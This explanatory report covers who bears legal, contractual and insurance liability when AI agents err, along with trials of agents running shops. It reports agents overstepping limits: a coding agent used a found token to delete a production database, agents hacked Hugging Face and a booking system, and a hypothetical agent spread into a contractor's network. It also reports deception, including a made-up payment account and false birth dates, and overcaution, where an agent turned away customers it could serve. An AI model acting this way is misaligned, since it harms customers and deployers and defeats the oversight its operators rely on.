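Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, he called AI agents tools and said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), reposted from the conservative site Townhall, quotes him at length. Ferguson argued that when AI companies announce that an agent broke loose, the audit trail shows that someone told it to do what it did.

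In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent there ran into a problem with its login details, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in about nine seconds. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules.

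The comparison to a hammer fits the PocketOS case poorly, because a hammer does not act on its own initiative. Ferguson's conclusion that the humans are responsible may still hold, because people had left a powerful token within the agent's reach and the cloud provider's platform did not require confirmation. But that conclusion does not settle whether PocketOS, the maker of the coding agent or the cloud provider should pay.

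Ferguson's remarks are also not law, as Brinsa points out, and the FTC had recently been doing less about AI. In March 2026, Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* found that the agency appeared to have largely stopped bringing cases against AI companies over what their products can do. The FTC had even set aside its own order against Rytr, a writing assistant that could generate fake customer reviews. Ferguson had dissented from that order in 2024, arguing that a supplier is to blame for its customers' deception only if it knows or has reason to know about it. Koenig (2026), in *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*, reports that in April he told lawmakers the FTC should not become an overarching AI regulator.

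These positions are consistent if Ferguson mainly blames whoever directs the tool. He would then give some leeway to the supplier of a general-purpose tool and much less to the business that puts it in front of customers.

Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, partly over agents that operated outside their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan also thinks Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard for record-keeping. That reads a lot into a conference appearance, but a company with no record of who authorised a task will find it hard to rebut an accusation.

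The espresso machine customer would benefit only indirectly. Consumers cannot sue under the FTC Act, and the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban.

### Why Europe's product rules leave out the refund

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is stricter than any of these rules, but it mainly covers manufacturers. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between the two, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

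The directive also makes some of this easier to prove. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If a system's complexity would make proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Blycha and colleagues note that the court also considers a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective.

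However, the directive provides compensation only for death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for work; and the loss of data not used for work.

Suppose the espresso machine customer lives in Lyon, and the agent's promise has cost her a €400 refund and €30 in postage. Nobody was hurt, nothing broke and she lost no data, so her loss is purely economic. Under the directive's preamble, pure economic loss should not trigger liability by itself. The directive would also usually make the software's manufacturer liable, rather than the retailer that promised her the money.

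She can recover money lost through damage the directive does cover. If the agent had told her that a machine built for 110 volts would work on French mains, and it had caught fire and ruined a €900 worktop, the worktop would count as damaged property. But she would have to show that the agent was a defective product and not just a source of wrong information. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product after its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The preamble to the new directive also says that information is not a product. The supplier would rely on both. She would reply that the supplier's software had generated the answer, and that software is a product. Courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

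The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. Claimants would still have had to prove the fault, and national law would still have determined which losses count. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

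The directive's withdrawal matters most to people without a contract, such as a competitor whose machines the agent falsely calls dangerous. The customer in Lyon can sue the retailer for breaking its promise, which is a contract claim that the directive would not have covered.

### The AI Act's duties on deployers

The EU's AI Act regulates deployers, mainly when they use AI for purposes it classes as high-risk. These include screening job applicants but not answering ordinary refund questions.

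An employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people with real authority to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them, and a rejected applicant can ask what part the AI played in the decision. Derek Mobley, by contrast, had to infer that his rejection was automated because it came in the middle of the night. An employer that breaks these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act gives the applicant no right to compensation.

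These duties were to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has barred employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2026 suppliers have had to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. A retailer that commissions an agent and runs it under its own name can count as the supplier for this purpose. Blycha and colleagues explain that a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the supplier's duties.

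### Singapore's voluntary framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It advises companies to limit in advance what an AI agent can access and do, make particular people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. It also advises companies to agree with their suppliers on who is responsible for what, and to give each agent an identity linked to a person or department.

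The framework is voluntary and carries no fines. Companies remain responsible for their agents under existing law, so a retailer that followed all its advice would still have to honour a contract its agent had made. The advice might matter more in a negligence case, because a judge could treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

### Whether agents have opened a gap in the law

Baker McKenzie concludes that existing American law generally makes the people and companies behind an agent accountable, even if some details are unsettled. The best argument against adding new laws is that liability already depends on sensible questions, such as what the company allowed the agent to do, what an outsider could reasonably believe and who could have prevented the harm. Air Canada and the German clinic both tried to disown their chatbots and lost under existing law. Legislators writing special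 rules for agents would also have to guess how agents will work in a few years. Ferguson adds that if new laws become necessary, lawmakers should not listen only to the established AI companies about how they would like to be regulated.

Before a court can decide who is liable, someone has to find out which AI agent did what and for whom. In the Air Canada case, everyone knew whose chatbot it was. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a harder case, in which a household asks an AI agent to speed up its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents, which use an outside network-mapping service. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. The suppliers' systems all report that they stayed within their limits,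 some AI agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the one that approved the connection.

Companies could run into the same trouble with ordinary purchases. Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent passes a search for packaging to agents run by three other companies, and one of those agents places a $12,000 order in the retailer's name. The retailer denies authorising the order, the company whose agent placed it says the agent only relayed a request, and the records are spread across all four companies.

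Defenders of existing law can fairly reply that this is mostly a problem of evidence. The packaging seller could have refused an order from an agent it could not identify, and a court can order all four companies to produce their records. That reply seems good enough for a dispute between established businesses, but it is much weaker if whoever ran the agent has dissolved the company or was anonymous from the start.

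Hacking law has a different weakness. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are not well equipped to cover what agents do, Zweifel-Keegan reports. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that when an AI agent gets into a computer, a person is "accessing" it under the federal hacking statute. Masnick (2026) observes in *Ninth Circuit* that the challenge is working out which person. The statute also requires intent, so in the household example, prosecutors might identify everyone involved and still find nobody who meant to enter the contractor's network.

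A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026 will test how far existing law can reach. It concerns several alleged cyberattacks, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. The claim is about what people at OpenAI did before the attacks, so it does not depend on treating an agent's choices as something a person intended.

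### Registers of AI agents

Blycha and colleagues propose a register that would show who is responsible for each AI agent, and they compare it to the registers for companies and vehicles. Registering a car helps an injured person find the owner, though it does not prevent accidents.

Identifying an AI agent is not much use to claimants if there is no money to pay them. Blycha and colleagues describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for three levels of registration. The first gives an agent an identifier. The second records its purpose, its deployer, the data it may use and how independently it acts, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return. The third adds a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available for claims.

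Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. An act would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so anyone harmed could trace the act to the owners, who could be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues also expect the AI systems in charge to avoid breaking the law, because paying damages would use up money and computing power they need for their goals.

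This responds to the objection that penalties don't work on software, but it is a prediction about how future agents will behave. An A-corp could also have too little money to cover the losses it causes. If one with $5,000 in assets caused a $200,000 loss, the victim could collect most of it only by showing that the owners should have prevented the loss.

The weakness of any register is that careless and dishonest operators are the least likely to sign up. Blycha and colleagues reply that registered businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would struggle to get payments, data or computing power. They concede that this would not stop an agent from breaking into a device, and it would work only if most businesses took part.

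The AI Act already requires suppliers to list their high-risk systems in a register, but the register does not show who is running a particular agent or what that agent may do. Even a complete register would not have helped Jake Moffatt, who always knew that he was dealing with Air Canada.

### Strict liability for deployers

Another proposal would make deployers pay for the harm their AI agents cause, even if the deployers were careful. The best argument for it starts from a perverse incentive that the legal scholar Noam Kolt has identified. A company might reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less, because under agency law a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control the principal has. Kolt also doubts that a foreseeability test suits systems that behave so unpredictably.

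Strict liability would also affect how much companies use agents. Suppose errors by a retailer's agent would cost outsiders $50,000 a year, and a check costing $10,000 a year would reduce that to $20,000. Under a negligence rule, the retailer buys the check, which counts as reasonable care, so it pays nothing more and outsiders bear the remaining $20,000. Under strict liability, it still buys the check but also pays the $20,000, for a total of $30,000. If the agent saves the retailer $25,000 a year, the retailer would keep it under negligence but drop it under strict liability.

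The usual objection, which Judge Cason raised in *Walters v. OpenAI*, is that a company would be liable for every error no matter what it did to prevent it. Blycha and colleagues add that unless companies have practical ways to manage and insure this risk, its size would discourage them from using agents at all. A small business owner, such as a café owner who licenses an ordering agent, has little influence over the agent's underlying model and might have to pay for a fault that only the model's maker could have fixed.

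Strict liability would make little difference for binding promises, because contract law already requires the retailer to keep its agent's promises, even if the retailer was careful. It would matter more to people who have no contract with the retailer, such as a competitor whose machines the agent calls dangerous.

Kolt would divide liability among the companies that design, deploy and use an agent, according to how well each could have prevented the harm and how much it can afford to pay. The café owner would fare better under this approach, but a court would have to work out what each company could have done, so the victim would still face much of the investigation that strict liability avoids.

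## Supplier contracts, insurance and who finally pays

Kolt proposes that courts divide the loss among the companies behind an agent, but most of those companies have already divided it by contract, usually in the supplier's favour. In Insurance Business' *When AI gets it wrong, the company holds the bag*, Paige Cheasley of the insurance broker Gallagher calls what a company can recover from its AI provider "a behind-the-scenes kind of story". Once the retailer has paid, what it gets back depends on its supply contract and insurance policies, which were often written without AI agents in mind.

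### What suppliers promise and disclaim

*Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance for companies that buy agents, reports that suppliers typically provide the software "as is", without promising that it is accurate, reliable or fit for the buyer's purpose. Many contracts also state that nobody should rely on the output, which for an agent includes its actions. If an agent misprices a product, the supplier can reply that it never promised correct prices, even if the buyer set the agent up properly.

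OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on November 13, 2026, make customers responsible for any purchases its agents make and for "actions they take and content they share on your behalf". Customers must also set suitable limits and review what the agents do. A retailer that never read its agent's chats would have trouble blaming OpenAI under these terms, even though it probably used an agent largely to avoid having to read them.

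Contract terms like OpenAI's do not bind people who never agreed to them. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Such terms would help the agent's supplier if the user blamed it, but not if the person who lost the place sued. Similarly, Workday's contracts with employers do not stop job applicants from suing it.

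Suppliers sometimes offer an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses from a stated kind of claim, usually over intellectual property. OpenAI will cover claims that a business customer's use of its output infringes someone's rights, with six exceptions. One exception is for output that the customer modified or combined with other companies' products, which could matter a lot for an agent connected to a retailer's own catalogue and payment system. Test versions of OpenAI's services are not covered. OpenAI's indemnity might cover a retailer whose agent copied a photographer's picture into an advertisement, but it would not cover one whose agent promised a late refund.

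Many contracts also exclude some kinds of loss entirely, including lost profits, lost data and "consequential" losses, which arise from the buyer's particular circumstances. Clifford Chance points out that these are the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. For example, an agent might reduce profits by mispricing a product, or a coding agent might delete a database.

### Is a cap of twelve months' fees normal?

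Even when a supplier is liable, its contract usually caps how much the customer can recover. People often describe a cap of twelve months' fees as the norm. State of AI, a reference site, lists that figure for OpenAI's 2025 business agreement, and the greater of six months' fees or $100 for Anthropic's 2024–2025 terms. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes the model maker Cohere's cap as "total fees paid or payable by Customer in the twelve (12) months" before the claim. The video company Synthesia has a similar cap.

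Three of these four suppliers fit the norm, but four well-known companies are too few to generalise from. A larger study of AI contracts, published in March 2025 by the contract-rating firm TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, found that 88% of AI suppliers cap their own liability. This confirms that caps are normal, but not that they are usually set at a year's fees. According to State of AI, the same study found that 33% of suppliers offer an intellectual property indemnity and that only 17% of contracts promise that the product will work as documented. Without such a promise, a buyer may find it hard to show that a faulty agent breached the contract.

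OpenAI's liability cap does not apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or its indemnities, according to the clause ConductAtlas quotes. A customer might get past a cap like this if the supplier knew for a month that an update was making agents misprice goods and told nobody, but an ordinary bug would probably not be enough.

### A $5 million pricing error

Suppose the retailer's agent offers $400 espresso machines for $300 in the weeks before Christmas, and 50,000 people order one. The discount is believable, so the retailer honours the orders and takes in $5 million less than it would have at full price. This figure assumes that everyone would have paid $400, which the supplier would dispute. The supplier's liability is capped at one year's fees, which are $240,000.

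If the supplier's disclaimer holds, the retailer recovers nothing. If the retailer proves a breach of contract, it recovers at most $240,000, or 4.8% of its loss. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a separate, higher cap for output errors. State of AI puts that cap at two to three times the annual contract value, which would be at most $720,000 here. The retailer would need a cap of almost 21 times its annual fees to recover everything.

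Now suppose the retailer also has insurance that covers its agent's pricing errors, with a $500,000 deductible (the part of a loss the retailer must bear itself). The table shows what each arrangement would pay if the retailer could keep whatever it recovered from the supplier.

| Arrangement | Supplier pays | Insurer pays | Retailer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer holds, no insurance | $0 | $0 | $5,000,000 |
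| Cap of one year's fees, no insurance | $240,000 | $0 | $4,760,000 |
| Cap of three years' fees, no insurance | $720,000 | $0 | $4,280,000 |
| One-year cap, policy with a $2 million limit | $240,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,760,000 |
| One-year cap, policy with a $5 million limit | $240,000 | $4,500,000 | $260,000 |

An insurer that has paid a claim can often pursue the supplier in the retailer's place. If the insurer keeps the $240,000, the retailer in the last row bears the full $500,000 deductible.

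A higher cap can also be worth less than it appears. If each machine costs the retailer $320, it loses $20 on every sale, or $1 million in total, and misses out on another $4 million in profit. If the contract excludes lost profits, the retailer could recover no more than $1 million, even with a cap of ten years' fees ($2.4 million). If each machine costs only $280, the retailer makes money on every sale and might recover nothing.

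The insurance payment depends on how the policy counts losses. If the pricing error is one event, the loss is far above the deductible. If each order is a separate event, the retailer has 50,000 losses of $100, each below the deductible, and the insurer owes nothing. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, advise insurers to consider specifying in their policies what makes such losses count as one event.

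The supplier might try to pass its share on to the maker of the underlying model, the company best placed to fix that model. If the supplier pays the maker $60,000 a year under a contract with the same kind of cap, it can recover at most $60,000, or 1.2% of the loss.

### Whether suppliers should accept more risk

Suppliers have a reasonable case for caps. They cannot see or control every use of their products. A model maker, for example, may not know whether a customer is using its model to price a coffee or a mortgage. In the example, the retailer chose to let the agent set prices without a check, when it could have blocked any discount above 15%. A supplier that accepted the whole risk would also have to charge for it, so careful customers would help pay for the losses of careless ones. If one customer in a hundred had a $5 million loss each year, the supplier would need another $50,000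 from every customer, which would raise the $240,000 fee by about a fifth.

Deployers reply that they cannot control the model either. Clifford Chance describes a contradiction in contracts that make the customer responsible for legal compliance even though the supplier largely controls whether the agent stays within the permissions the customer set. The customer may also have no contractual right to see the agent's logs or to get the supplier's help with an investigation. A supplier that can lose at most a year's fees also has less reason to spend money preventing large errors.

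The suppliers have a better case for not paying for everything than for paying so little when they are at fault. A retailer can limit how far prices fall, but it cannot test an update it has not been told about. A higher cap for errors caused by the supplier's own changes would account for both points, though the two sides would then argue over the cause.

Suppliers have so far accepted more risk mainly over copyright. Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend business customers sued over the output of its Copilot assistants, and Clifford Chance notes that other indemnities now extend to AI output, with many conditions. The firm expects suppliers to accept more risk for agents, as they did when businesses moved to cloud software, but it names no supplier that has done so. No large model maker appears to have accepted general liability for its agents' decisions.

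GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, describes one alternative, a warranty that pays if a chatbot "operates outside its defined parameters and causes financial loss". The customer does not have to sue the technology provider first. That would be an improvement for the retailer, provided the defined parameters covered prices.

### What ordinary insurance covers

Most companies already have several insurance policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that such policies accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell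 new products. But Trout's co-authors include people from established insurers, who have less to gain from alarming their own customers.

General liability insurance covers injury, property damage, and certain other wrongs such as publicly disparaging a competitor's goods. It might pay if the retailer's agent gave wrong advice about voltage and a machine caught fire. It would not usually pay a refund the agent had promised or make up the $5 million, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged.

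Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions, covers claims that paid work was careless. A consultancy might claim on it if a client relied on invented sources and lost money. Many policies do not cover refunding the fee, however, as Deloitte did in Australia. Technology companies buy a version that covers faults in their software. The retailer might benefit from its supplier's policy, but the liability cap would still limit the claim.

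Most cyber insurance policies require a security event, such as a break-in, so they may not cover a retailer whose software has gone wrong. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that an agent can cause a loss while using access the company deliberately gave it. The theft at Binance, which involved intruders, fits such a policy much better than a coding agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database. QBE, a large insurer, says it will still cover conventional cyber incidents in which AI played a part. But some insurers may not count a costly decision by an agent that worked as designed as a cyber event, which would leave the pricing error uncovered.

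Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against the people who run a company. Shareholders might sue the retailer's executives for telling them that its AI had strong controls when nobody had tested it. PropertyCasualty360's *AI risks and D&O insurance* (2026) lists the Air Canada chatbot among AI failures that matter for these policies. Shareholders probably would not sue over the $812 in that case, but they might sue over $5 million.

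### The exclusions introduced for 2026

Insurers can end the uncertainty about silent cover by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms that many American insurers use, issued three optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The first removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising wrongs arising out of generative AI. The second applies only to advertising wrongs and similar claims, and the third only to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work.

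Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the form for advertising wrongs, defines generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". That would include the retailer's agent, and also ChatGPT when an employee uses it to draft an advertisement. A chatbot that only repeats answers an employee wrote would seem to fall outside the definition. Two retailers whose chatbots made the same false claim that a competitor's machines were dangerous could therefore have different cover, depending on whether AI generated the claim or an employee wrote it.

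The insurer W. R. Berkley has a much broader exclusion for professional, directors' and fiduciary policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes it as applying to any use of AI, and even to a company's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI. A consultancy with this exclusion could have no cover for false citations that a subcontractor generated with AI without telling it.

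It is not clear how many policies contain such exclusions. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American asked regulators for permission to use them, but an insurer with permission may still choose not to. In July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. By November, Lucas (2026) was telling brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients had not checked theirs.

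Research by the broker Willis, cited in Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, found that between January 2025 and January 2026 professional liability insurers moved from policies that did not mention AI to either explicit cover or absolute exclusions. This is hard to reconcile with the estimate that over 90% of the exposure was still under policies that did not mention AI two months later, although that estimate covers many kinds of policy, and older wording stays in force until renewal.

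No leading court case has settled how far the exclusions reach. An insurer might argue that the Christmas loss arose out of AI because an agent set the price, while the retailer might blame an employee who typed the wrong discount into the agent's instructions. Insurers also have a commercial reason to be careful with exclusions, since a company that uses AI in most of its work may not want a policy that excludes AI.

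### Policies written for AI errors

A smaller group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In April 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy that covers claims over AI errors, including false answers, and is backed by insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. AIUC followed that July.

These policies may not cover every mistake. When Armilla's policy launched, the Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. The policy could pay for claims that resulted from that decline. If the retailer's agent had made the same mistake in one of every fifty refund chats from its first day, its accuracy would not have declined, and the insurer could say that the agent was performing as expected.

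Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, existing types of policy and exclusions. They found that insurers were specialising, with some publicly emphasising models that get worse over time and others false answers, copyright claims or deepfakes. Three people coded each combination, mostly from public descriptions, and counted a threat as covered if the insurer's product page named it. Leung and colleagues acknowledge that the contracts might cover much less. A retailer would have to read the policy to learn whether "AI error" includes a wrong price that the agent had permission to offer.

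*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), cited by Trout and colleagues, reports a survey in which more than 90% of business leaders said they needed insurance cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey may overstate demand, because respondents didn't have to pay the premium and the publisher, the Geneva Association, has insurance executives as its members. For a retailer that pays $50,000 a year for its existing insurance, 10% more is only $5,000. An insurer that expected the $5 million loss once in a hundred years would need an extra $50,000 a year just to cover its claims.

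### Why agents are hard to price

To set a premium, an insurer needs to know how often losses happen and how large they are, and it has little of this information for AI agents. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appeared. Insurers cannot tell from public records whether these companies have few losses or quietly pay for their mistakes, as a retailer would when it honours a wrong price.

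A Gallagher survey cited by Insurance Business found that one in five insurance professionals had customers with losses linked to AI. But one broker may have thousands of customers, so the survey doesn't show what share of companies lost money or how much they lost. The number of lawsuits is also a poor measure of these losses. Insurance Journal cites another Gallagher study that found a 978% rise in AI-related lawsuits from 2021 to 2025, but the largest categories it mentions are patent and copyright claims, which have little to do with an agent's promises.

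Data on past losses would also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so three years of claims would mostly come from systems no longer in use. They propose setting premiums partly by testing each agent. Gallagher Re, which arranges insurance for insurers, warns that standard AI benchmarks do not give insurers the information they need, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

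Even with better data, insurers would still face the risk that many customers have losses at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than twenty. If they all use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the insurer has no claims in most years and 1,000 in a bad one. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer must be able to pay $1 billion in a single year.

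An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not 10,000 claims that all came from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* Some policies therefore exclude failures that affect many customers together. A retailer with such a policy might be covered if it had set up its agent badly, but not if a faulty model update had caused the same loss at thousands of companies. It would then have only its capped claim against the supplier, which thousands of other customers would also be suing.

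PYMNTS's *AI CEOs Could Be Held Liable For Rogue Model Actions* (2026) relays an October 2026 Financial Times report that insurers expected multimillion-dollar claims over "rogue" AI agents. Their concern followed incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to Sina's *英媒称保险公司正准备应对因AI代理“失控”而引发的数百万美元索赔* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, insurance executives thought that people harmed might sue the heads of AI companies, and that the companies' directors' liability insurance might have to pay.

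These expectations concern AI developers and do not show that a retailer's refund agent has become riskier. A warning from the broker Lockton is closer to the retailer's situation. *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026) reports the broker's view that insurers may assess and price transactions by agents differently as human safeguards become less effective. An insurer might then want to know how often the retailer's agent breaks its refund rules, and whether anyone would notice before the next 50,000 orders.

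## Tests of how often AI agents break company rules

Court cases would do little to help an insurer estimate how often the retailer's agent breaks its refund rules, because they start with a mistake and rarely mention the conversations that went well. Researchers have tried to measure how often AI agents break rules by letting them run small businesses and by testing them in staged customer-service conversations.

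### A shop run by Claude

In spring 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

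Customers soon found that Claudius gave in easily. It handed out many discount codes, let people use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It also offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up 99% of its customers by one employee's count. A shop that gives nearly everyone 25% off has to mark up its goods by more than a third to make a profit on those sales. When the employee pointed out the problem, Claudius said it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

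One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. It bought a large number and priced them below what it had paid, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.

An ordinary shop would probably have had to honour many of these sales, since Claudius had authority over prices and customers usually can't tell what goods cost the shop. The shop could probably have refused to hand over a cube that Claudius had only promised as a gift, but it would have struggled to get back one it had already given away.

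For a time, Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. A customer who did so could fairly argue that the shop should bear the loss because she had paid as instructed.

### An AI manager that usually said yes

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) described a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had a system for tracking customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could collect payment before ordering. It still had to check with a person before buying anything. Weeks with losses became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

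Anthropic found that one of the most effective changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures. Claudius used to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. After the change, it had to research both first. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but they were more realistic.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. These cost a shop the whole price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Suppose a shop sells $10 items and gives ten discounts of 20% and one refund a week, which costs it $30. Two discounts and three refunds would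 cost it $34.

Anthropic suspects that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because the same model ran both. Two agents that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten if they always miss the same errors.

It is hard to tell how much each change helped, because Anthropic made several at overlapping times and its employees were getting tired of asking for deals. Some employees began making stranger requests. One engineer proposed fixing a price for onions to be bought in January, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound before another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a colleague as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to employ anyone. A court probably wouldn't enforce the onion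 contract, but a person who had already worked a shift would expect to be paid.

Anthropic does not say how many conversations Claudius had, so nobody can turn these stories into an error rate.

### Businesses that dealt with strangers

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of businesses that serve the public. In April 2026 it opened a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000 to spend. The shop had made sales but no profit by August, according to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Luna had written an attendance policy but then forgotten it. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna recommended dismissing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out the recommendation. An employer that ignores a rule for months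 can find it harder to rely on that rule later.

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona, an AI agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. *Meet Mona* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. Foolish orders like these usually bind the buyer, because a supplier has no reason to ask whether the buyer can use the goods.

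The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, began on November 30, 2026. Three leading models each started five online businesses, and all fifteen lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000 and had to follow a few rules, including no unsolicited sales messages, easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

Google's Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. It made one sale and lost an average of $256 per business. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date. It made 11 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, though it made no sales. It interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including one it could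 have served in time.

Astra's result shows why counting broken rules is not enough. An agent that refuses every refund will never grant a late one, but it will also turn down customers who are entitled to their money, the error Britain's consumer regulator warned about.

Astra's predecessor had done much better in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has each model run a vending business for a simulated year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average over five runs. The simulated profit is not much of a guide to attracting real customers to a new website in 77 hours, which is a different job.

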